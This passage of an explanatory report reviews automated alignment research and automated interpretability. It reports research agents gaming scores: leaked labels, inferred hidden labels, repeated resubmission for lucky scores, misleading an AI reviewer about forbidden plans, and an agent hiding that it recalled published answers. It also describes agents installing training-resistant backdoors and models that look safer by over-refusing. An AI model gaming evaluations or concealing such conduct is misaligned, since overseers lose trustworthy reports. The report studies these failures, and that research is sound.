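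Combining benchmarks mattered because agents that optimised a single benchmark made little or no progress on other tests. One team's best method closed 71% of the gap on the prompt-injection benchmark it was optimised for, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a second test of the same problem and made results worse on a third. Three other teams each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark and improved their results on it, but made no overall gain on the tests they had not seen.

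With several benchmarks, the agents improved all ten behaviours. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap. The leading method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers had chosen these unseen benchmarks to test the same underlying problem in a new setting. For example, a method that stopped a model from lying under pressure was tested on new kinds of pressure, but not on lying when instructed to.

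### What the audits found

A more open-ended check came from Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits of the kind Leike describes. The auditing model invented its own scenarios, in conversations of one, three or five turns. The judge model then rated the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst. The agents' chosen methods lowered these ratings for almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also held when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

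This is better evidence than the benchmark score because the researchers did not use Petri to choose the methods. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and the research agents were Claude models too, so they may share blind spots that a more varied set of auditors would not.

Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two of the failures. They ranked only methods that had passed the capability checks and had a positive geometric mean, so even the lowest-ranked ones had improved every benchmark:

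| Model or method | Deception (audit rating) | Prompt injection (audit rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked method | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. From there to the top, prompt injection improved by only 0.4 points and deception did not improve. The lowest-ranked deception method raised the model's benchmark scores but made it behave worse in audits than before training.

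The agents may have got everything they could from these benchmarks, the small models may have been close to as safe as they could get, or the audits may have been too noisy to detect slow progress. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, which is too few to settle the question. Their results suggest that much of the later search had little effect on behaviour outside the benchmarks, but they don't show the steady decline that Gao and colleagues found when they optimised a proxy too far.

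In another experiment, the researchers repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking, this time accepting only proposals that an AI judge considered surprising. For sycophancy, the new winner beat the original on the benchmarks but did worse in audits, where it was barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the two winners had about the same benchmark scores, but the new one behaved much more safely in audits. Someone choosing by benchmark score would have picked the worse method for sycophancy and had no reason to prefer either for power seeking.

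### Side effects the score did not include

A safety method can also make a model less useful. Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, and rejected those that got clearly worse. Instruction-following still fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The tests were so small that a model could lose about 11 points without being rejected. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all ten models suggests that the training made them worse at following instructions.

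The researchers found a more obvious drawback when they gave twelve agents a week to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. This time the score came from the Petri audit itself. The best acceptable model scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. Every model that scored between these two failed the same check.

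The researchers added the refusal check beforehand because they knew a model can look safer by refusing more. Without it, the search would have chosen a less helpful model with more than twice the score. A similar run on a 72-billion-parameter model had the same problem. The checks can only catch side effects that someone thought to measure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have damaged abilities they didn't test.

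### How fair was the human comparison?

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours before they overtook it.

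The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. An idea that damaged a model's general abilities scored zero, even if a small adjustment might have fixed the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck in the measurements made it look better than it was. They present the results as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

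In the deception results, the agents' lead over human researchers depends on which methods are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%. But the agents' average includes only the best method from each search, while the human average includes individual proposals, good and bad. When Anthropic compared the best agent method with the best human proposal, the agents were ahead by 20%.

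Those two methods also used the same idea. The model often answered correctly when asked a neutral question but denied the same fact when a user put pressure on it, so both methods recorded its neutral answer and trained it to give that answer under pressure. The agents' version added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything. In this case, the agents' advantage seems to have come more from refining the idea than from finding a new one.

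### Aligning a stronger model

Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to the plan of having each generation of AI help align the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

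The result suggests that an agent can fix known problems in a large, modern model with very little data. It doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace Anthropic's usual alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the comparison covered only the ten failures in the study, while the released model's training had to address many other problems. Petri had been an independent check in the main experiments, but here it was the score that Sonnet 5 was optimizing. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers often use to make models more capable.

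### Arcadia Impact's three runs

The two Anthropic studies used scores that the researchers had carefully prepared. Arcadia Impact describes runs on three less polished tasks. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on the same problem and submitted results to a shared leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

**Learning invented concepts.** The agents had to teach a model to associate certain features, such as the colour red, a dog and a triangle, so that it could fill in the rest when it saw only some of them. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, thought that all the agents had stayed focused on it. A closer look showed that one had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another had started to optimise directly against the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-copies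 of a method in the hope of a lucky score. The run still produced useful work.

**Installing a lasting backdoor.** A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. The agents had to install one that would survive further training without harming the model's other abilities. Their methods reached the maximum score on the leaderboard almost immediately. The agents then designed harder tests of their own and used them to find a method that worked. When Arcadia Impact repeated the run with one fewer agent, much the same thing happened.

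**Writing a persuasive post.** The agents had to gather evidence that Claude was spreading its own opinions among AI safety researchers, and write a blog post arguing the case. An LLM judge supplied most of the feedback. The agents noticed that the judge gave the same text different scores (one version received both 5.75 and 3.0), so they began resubmitting the same post until it got a high score. As a result, the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions.

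The researchers asked the agents to try something new, changed the scoring and gave them a human-written draft to build on. Each time, the agents soon went back to resubmitting. The same thing happened in a second run with a different Claude model. Arcadia Impact notes that the original instructions told the agents to maximise the score, which conflicted with the later requests to do better research. Telling them to argue for a fixed conclusion may also have suggested that misrepresenting the evidence was acceptable.

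Arcadia Impact considers the backdoor run by far the most successful, and concludes that its agents do their best work when raising a score is not their priority. The agents could no longer improve the score, so they were free to pursue what the researchers wanted. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in how easily agents could test their work. An agent can test a backdoor by training the model further and checking whether the hidden behaviour survives, but it has no comparable experiment to show that a blog post is fair and convincing. Arcadia Impact did not run the backdoor task with a harder score that the agents could still improve, so their success might be due more to the task than to the lack of a target.

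### How the agents cheated

Agents cheated or gamed the score in all three sets of runs, though their methods depended on what the evaluation allowed. In the weak-to-strong study, some found patterns in the data that gave away the answers, and some worked out hidden labels from the scores the server returned. Others kept choosing random starting points that happened to score well, or ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these methods. When the researchers fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

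Limiting the number of submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With a more practical limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a better score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was the method the researchers reported.

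Cheating probably succeeded less often partly because the design was stricter. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, the evaluator kept the hidden data under a separate user account, and the monitor had to approve the code. But the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the researchers caught. They used Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, to look for suspicious behaviour, including in the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal an intention to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

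Telling an agent the true goal may not stop it from chasing lucky scores. In the comments on Arcadia Impact's post, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a reader describes asking Claude Fable to write a program that redraws images as polygons. The instructions explained that the true goal was to do well on a hidden set of images and that the visible score was only a proxy. The reader asked for 20 submissions, and the last 13 were versions of the same program with different random starting points.

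Arcadia Impact found many of its examples by copying an agent's conversation partway through a run and asking the copy about its goals. A judge model then compared the answers and the agent's behaviour with what the researcher had wanted. Some agents admitted that they were trying to get lucky. Another commenter doubted that such answers were reliable, since a direct question can influence the reply, and suggested relying more on the agents' hundreds of submissions. The submissions are harder to fake but also hard to read, because the agents used more and more private jargon to describe their work as each run went on.

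### Did the agents need directions?

The results of the two Anthropic studies seem to conflict on whether people should tell agents where to start. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent received a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine the model's internal workings or changing the weight given to different training examples. The other team received no suggestions and soon concentrated on a few similar ideas. The team with suggestions improved faster and finished higher, though the other team still reached almost three times the human baseline.

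Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving agents detailed ideas from experienced researchers. The 30 runs that started from a human idea had similar results to the 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. In a separate test on jailbreaks, they gave each of five agents a different human idea. This made the agents' early proposals more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts and the final scores were no better.

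How specific the direction was may explain part of the difference. A vague suggestion keeps agents on different approaches but lets them adapt to their results, whereas a detailed proposal commits them to a method before they have tested it. In early trials, Wen and colleagues also found that agents did much worse when they had to choose from a list of specific ideas Claude had written beforehand. A fixed sequence of research steps held them back too, because they could no longer run a quick experiment before committing to a full one.

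The agents in the later study also started with more information, because other agents had first surveyed the published methods. Teams with and without human ideas could both read this survey. For well-studied problems, it may already have contained most of what the human researchers could contribute. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used variations on one published approach. Such a narrow search may do little harm when a good method has already been published, but it could hurt results on a newer problem.

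The evidence against detailed human ideas comes from many repeated runs, so it is stronger than the evidence for vague suggestions. Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind in their main test, and the teams might have differed partly by chance. Neither study tested both types of direction on the same problem, so it is still unclear how much the wording of the directions mattered.

Human decisions about what the agents could try had a larger effect. In one set of sycophancy experiments, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to training a model to imitate examples. The agents could create as many examples as they liked, but their best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. When the researchers allowed one more technique, which trains a model to match the predictions of a fixed copy of itself, the best method closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, it closed 26.4%. Each figure comes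 from a single run, but the pattern resembles what Gideoni and colleagues found in mathematics, where widening the range of possible solutions helped more than changing the search algorithm.

### From finding methods to designing tests

A high score was most informative in the weak-to-strong study, where the researchers knew the correct labels. The score of 0.97 showed that the agents had nearly solved the problem on one dataset with one pair of models, and the mathematics result showed that the solution worked beyond that dataset. In the study of ten failures, a high score meant that a model misbehaved less on the chosen benchmarks, and researchers needed the audits to show that its behaviour had improved more widely. The highest scores in Arcadia Impact's blog-post run reflected little more than how many times an agent had resubmitted its work.

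Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic suggests that agents might run enough experiments to "brute force" discoveries that would otherwise require a researcher with unusually good judgement. People would still need to make sure that the experiments measure the right thing. Anthropic also stresses that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success.

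The researchers also became more cautious about their own benchmarks. In the first version of the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human," decided whether a method worked. In the later version, they called the benchmarks "pre-specified" instead of objective and limited the title to "well-characterized" failures. Human judgement still affected the result, because people had chosen the benchmarks, checked samples of the answers and decided which side effects to measure.

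Agents might take over some of this work, but they are not yet good at it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for other research agents. It built ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds, using AI models' attempts at the tasks and criticism from AI reviewers. When the agent worked without human guidance, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the finished benchmark, which left almost no room to measure improvement.

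Human guidance helped more when it was detailed. One benchmark tested whether a model could tell if a scientist's reply had resolved a reviewer's criticism. When a person described the aim in one sentence, Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the benchmark the agent produced. With a detailed specification and selected sources, the agent produced a harder version, on which Opus 5 scored 65.9. The effect was smaller on another benchmark, which tested whether a model could recognise research ideas that had already failed. Detailed guidance lowered the score there from 90.7 to 84.4.

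Broken questions can produce low scores just as hard ones can, so Li and colleagues used AI reviewers to check whether the tasks were valid, correct and solvable. In one case, the reviewers found that evidence files meant to be neutral gave away the answers. Only one run had no guidance, and its agent had chosen a different topic, which limits the comparison. The benchmarks also measured research ability, not alignment. Still, detailed human input made a clear difference here, whereas it made none when agents searched for methods against a score that people had already designed.

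The weak-to-strong problem may offer a way past this bottleneck. Anthropic suggests that if agents found a method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train AI systems to judge fuzzier questions, such as whether a research project is well planned. Human judgements would replace the weak teacher's labels. The method would have to work much more consistently than the current ones, which did worse on code and have not produced a measurable gain in a production model. It would also be harder to test without a full set of correct answers.

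Some alignment failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in earlier models for anyone to study. Chen and colleagues point out that agents then have nothing to optimise. They propose training a model on records of earlier generations of AI to predict which failures the next generation is likely to have. They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Both are proposals for future work, and the forecasts would be hardest to check for failures unlike any in the records.

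## What does automated interpretability show about searching without known answers?

Wen and colleagues could score their agents because they had the correct labels. Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work internally, rarely have correct answers to score against. Nobody has a list of what each part of a large language model does, so a program can't mark an explanation right or wrong.

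Interpretability matters to alignment because a model's outputs may not reveal whether it is deceiving people. If researchers could recognise deception in the model's internal calculations, they could approach questions that are too dangerous to test directly. A large model has far more parts than people could examine by hand, so researchers have tried for several years to automate the work. Their results show what a large search can achieve when the answers are unknown.

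### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. A neuron is a unit that computes one of these numbers, and its activation is the number it computes at a particular word. If a neuron's activation were high only at words about films, a researcher might conclude that it detects films.

Most neurons are less specific, and one may respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons. It represents each one as a pattern across many neurons, which researchers call a feature. Only a few concepts come up in any one passage, so the patterns can overlap without much confusion.

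A circuit is a group of components that carry out a task together. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 tends to continue with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. Some heads detect that one name appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

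### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2

The first large automated attempt came from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to explain the neurons of GPT-2:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that show where a neuron was active, and writes a short explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives an example: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
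2. GPT-4 then uses only the explanation to simulate the neuron, predicting how active it would be at each word of a text.
3. A program compares the simulated activations with the real ones. The closer they match, the higher the score.

The team did this for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 neurons (about one in 300) had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 could not explain many of the interesting ones. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

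Some of this looked fixable with more search. Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations after thinking of counterexamples, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations. OpenAI presented the project as a step towards automating alignment research, and expected explanations to improve as models did.

But the score measures only how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron is active at full stops. It might help the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. "Active at full stops" would score highly in either case without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation and warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because it only describes a correlation.

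Intervening on a neuron is a stronger test. If a neuron represents the concept of a film, changing its activation should change how the model handles films. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied this test to OpenAI's explanations. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts they supposedly represented.

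### Plausible features from random networks

Because single neurons were hard to explain, many researchers turned to features, which they extract with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. One layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, produces 2,304 numbers at each word. A typical SAE for that layer has 73,728 features, of which perhaps 160 are active at once.

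During training, the SAE adjusts its features to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the list of real activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, and z lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using too many features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures whether a feature means anything. Researchers hope that if a few features can reconstruct the activations accurately, those features will match the concepts the model uses.

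An SAE can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an open-source pipeline that uses LLMs to explain them. The pipeline scores the explanations with less compute than OpenAI's simulation method. In one test, a model reads passages with certain words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks are in the right places.

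Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what such scores mean by applying the same tools to networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the parameters of the Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting networks. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was clear in the smallest models but narrow in the largest, which had 6.9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced each word given to a trained model with new random noise every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

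The explanations of the random networks may still have been true. Even a random network processes the same word similarly each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only at the word "river", and an LLM can describe it correctly. But the description doesn't reveal anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different words activated each feature. Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of trained networks were less tied to particular words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. This simple extra measurement revealed a difference that the standard score had missed.

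In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga argues that the study is better evidence about poor automatic explanations than about SAEs. This reading is reasonable, but it leaves researchers without a reliable score for deciding whether an SAE has worked.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In its more realistic setting, where some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of SAE reconstructed the data equally well, each accounting for about 71% of its variation. However, one kind recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, so reconstruction scores would not have identified the best one. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE could therefore easily miss a feature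 for a rare behaviour, such as a model deceiving its overseers.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. The comparison is slightly less damning than these scores suggest, because in the mildest version each feature could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction and so could still learn something real. Still, the scores are too close for these tests to show that ordinary SAEs have found the model's own concepts.

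### Many explanations of one small network

Even a perfect score may not identify the right explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network so small that they could list its possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, for example:

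- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers wanted to know which method the network used to compute XOR, and which parts of the network carried it out. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR correctly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent labelings on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

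The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a method and looking for neurons that might carry out its steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons' values changed the network's output exactly as the method predicted. They tried only two methods and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. Causal tests are stricter than correlations, but here they also left more than one possible explanation.

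A search that stopped at its first success would have reported a perfect score without showing that thousands of rival explanations scored equally well. The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. None of the networks had exactly one explanation of this kind.

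These were toy networks, and nobody can list every explanation of a language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't limited to logic puzzles.

Whether it matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results, so they can use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, an explanation of a network may be good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

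The comparison with physics is less reassuring for alignment. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so Méloux and colleagues could check them all. Tests of a language model cover a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet, and two explanations that fit every test might predict different behavior in the situations researchers can't test, where they most need an explanation.

### Judging tools by their practical use

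One response is to test whether an explanation helps with a task that has a clear result, rather than whether it is true. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) set up two such tasks for 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For detection, a method had to recognise whether a passage contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For steering, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answers while still writing fluently and following instructions.

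The simplest rival to SAEs was a method called difference-in-means. It finds a direction for a concept by subtraction:

direction = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

A program detects the concept by measuring how far a passage's activations point in that direction, and it steers the model by adding some of the direction to the activations.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
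|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE feature with an automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | Not tested | 0.615 |

Even a method that counts words detected concepts better than SAE features with automatic labels. Wu and colleagues partly attributed this to the labels, which tended to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. The table supports this explanation for detection, because using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the same change did not improve steering.

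An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a task closer to safety, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar requests, because a detector using only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. They compared SAE-based detectors with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the raw activations. The probe was almost perfect, even on new datasets and jailbreaks. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit its training examples. One using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests.

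Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests. The SAE had apparently lost some of the information about harmful intent, so choosing among its features more cleverly could not have fully recovered it.

SAEs helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well, and that adding SAEs to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent gain. A companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how early results repeatedly looked like successes for SAEs until the team tried hard to find a strong alternative.

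Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic SAE research, though they kept SAEs as one tool among others. By the end of 2025, the same team had changed its approach more generally. Nanda (2025) argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for judging interpretability research by objective proxy tasks tied to specific safety goals, instead of trying to understand a model completely. Researchers can then score their methods, but only on a proxy, and a method that detects harmful requests from users may not detect harmful plans in a model.

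### Networks whose circuits are known

Another response is to build networks for which the answer is known. Tracr translates a short, human-written algorithm into the parameters of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because people wrote the algorithm, they know what each component does. These networks look quite unlike trained ones, so the InterpBench benchmark uses versions that have been retrained to make their parameters and activations more like those of ordinary trained networks, while keeping each step of the algorithm in its original component.

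In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these networks to test AI agents. One network reads a series of letters and reports what fraction so far are "x". Given c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component detects each "x", and another turns the detections into a running fraction.

Finding the components that matter is already largely automatic. Programs remove or replace parts of a network to identify those that affect the answer, and faster versions estimate the effects without testing each part separately. Khan and colleagues therefore told the agents which components to study and asked what each one did. For each component, the agent inspected its activations, proposed a role for it, and wrote code to test the proposal by intervention. If the test failed, the agent could propose another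 role, up to three in all.

The researchers then ran three of the models on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model:

| Model behind the agent | Component roles classified correctly | Network tasks described correctly | Llama components explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 of 10 |

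These are good results for a job that researchers had mostly done by hand, but the role scores should be compared with a baseline. There were only five roles to choose from, and an agent that always gave the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The agents did less well when they had to describe each component's role in words, where the best average score was 0.59 out of 1.

Gemini wrote the best task descriptions for the artificial networks but had by far the worst results on Llama. It often treated a component as important because its activations matched the answer, even when an intervention showed that the component made little difference. The Llama test covered a single circuit, so the ranking could easily change with another circuit. But if the ranking is similar on other circuits, a good score on networks with known circuits may be a poor predictor of how well an agent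 will do on a natural network.

Testing agents on natural circuits that people have already explained also has a problem, because the agents may remember the published explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuit analyses from published papers. The agent's explanations often matched the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for the Mary and John task, it could recite the components and their roles from memory. It never mentioned that it knew them while it was supposedly working them out.

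Haklay and colleagues scrambled the agent's experimental results to find out how much it relied on memory. Its performance held up under moderate scrambling but dropped sharply when most of the signal was gone, so the agent was using the evidence to some extent. Khan and colleagues left the Mary and John task out of their benchmark to avoid reliance on memory.

The published answers were not always reliable either. One paper had described an attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately than the paper would have lost marks.

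### Was the obstacle the search or the check?

Automation has produced a very large number of candidate explanations, and agents can now run experiments to test them. Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of about 14 per component, yet it did no better overall than a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and answered in a single response. Because the evaluation compared answers with published ones, it can't show whether the extra experiments added little or helped in ways the comparison missed.

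A partial reversal of the AxBench result is the clearest evidence that good candidates were already available. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used existing SAEs for Gemma-2-9B but replaced the automatic labels. They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular topic tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With the best matches from several of the sites, steering scores reached the level of LoRA, about 0.6 for this model. SAEs had scored below 0.2 in AxBench. Prompting was still better.

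Part of the improvement comes from an easier task, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features and tags that matched best, while AxBench covered 500 concepts from an existing list. Prompting scores also rose with the simpler tags. Even so, the search had found something useful, because the SAEs contained features with a strong causal effect that automatic labelling had failed to identify. Jørgensen and Hansen solved the labelling problem by using labels from people, which brought in known answers.

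Other failures came from the search, but only because it was optimising the wrong score. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the SAEs missed most of the rare features, and those in the harmful-intent study lost information that a probe could use. Both had been trained to reconstruct activations, which they could do well without the missing features. The reconstruction score was a weak guide from the start, so this isn't quite overoptimisation. A larger SAE might recover more features, but researchers would need some other test to know whether it had.

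Khan and colleagues knew what each component did, so they could see more precisely where agents went wrong. On a sample of 17 components, people rated how well each agent's proposals fitted its observations. The three leading models averaged 1.94 out of 2. Their plans for testing the proposals scored lower, averaging from 1.24 for Claude to 1.71 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 often couldn't carry out its plans, because only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

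Agents also often skipped the tests when they weren't required to run them. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without their fixed procedure. It described the network's task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as the structured agent did, but it ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. A lucky guess does no harm when someone can check it against a known answer, but a reader would have trouble telling a guess from a finding on a natural network.

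More capable models will probably fix much of this. Faulty code is an ordinary engineering problem, and newer models may need fewer tools. Willison (2026) describes a paper by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab in which GPT-6 Astra could interpret and modify a network given only a text file of its parameters. A better model can also consider several explanations at once. In *Automated Interpretability And Feature Discovery In Language Models With Agents* (2026), an agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to tell them apart. This is a sensible way to handle the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, and it works as long as some experiment gives a different result under each explanation.

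Researchers can also look for checks that need no human answers. Haklay and colleagues proposed swapping the internal parameters of two attention heads and measuring how much the model's predictions change. If they barely change, the heads probably do the same job, so an agent that groups heads by function should put them together. On the Mary and John task, groupings that did well on this test usually agreed with the published ones (a correlation of 0.74). On the same task in a Pythia model, the two were almost unrelated (0.03). The test also doesn't check whether the agent's description of a group is correct, only whether its members belong together.

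The practical comparisons also put SAEs at a disadvantage, because they used tasks with labelled examples. Difference-in-means and linear probes need such examples, while an SAE can in principle find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Labels existed for harmful requests, and the probe did better. For a capable model's hidden aims, researchers have few confirmed examples to train a probe on, apart from models in which they have planted a flaw themselves. That shortage would make unsupervised search most valuable there, but it would also make the findings hardest to check.

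## Can more search replace insight and research judgement?

Automated interpretability produced many candidate explanations, but people still had to decide which were meaningful. AI researchers call this skill research judgement, or research taste. Supporters of automated research hope that agents can make up for weak judgement by testing far more ideas than people could.

Whether more search can replace insight depends on what "insight" means. It can mean choosing a question, which includes deciding what would count as an answer. It can also mean inventing a concept, such as the link between equations and symmetry, which mathematicians took decades to appreciate. Or it can mean interpreting a result, including judging whether an experiment has shown anything. A model could be good at one of these and poor at the others, and tests published in 2026 give quite different results for each.

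### The case for more attempts

If good research taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, Wen and colleagues write, it is "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". In their weak-to-strong study, agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. Researchers can also choose a worse method because it seems elegant. For example, estimating the probability that each label is correct sounds sophisticated, but it might do worse than training a model on its own predictions.

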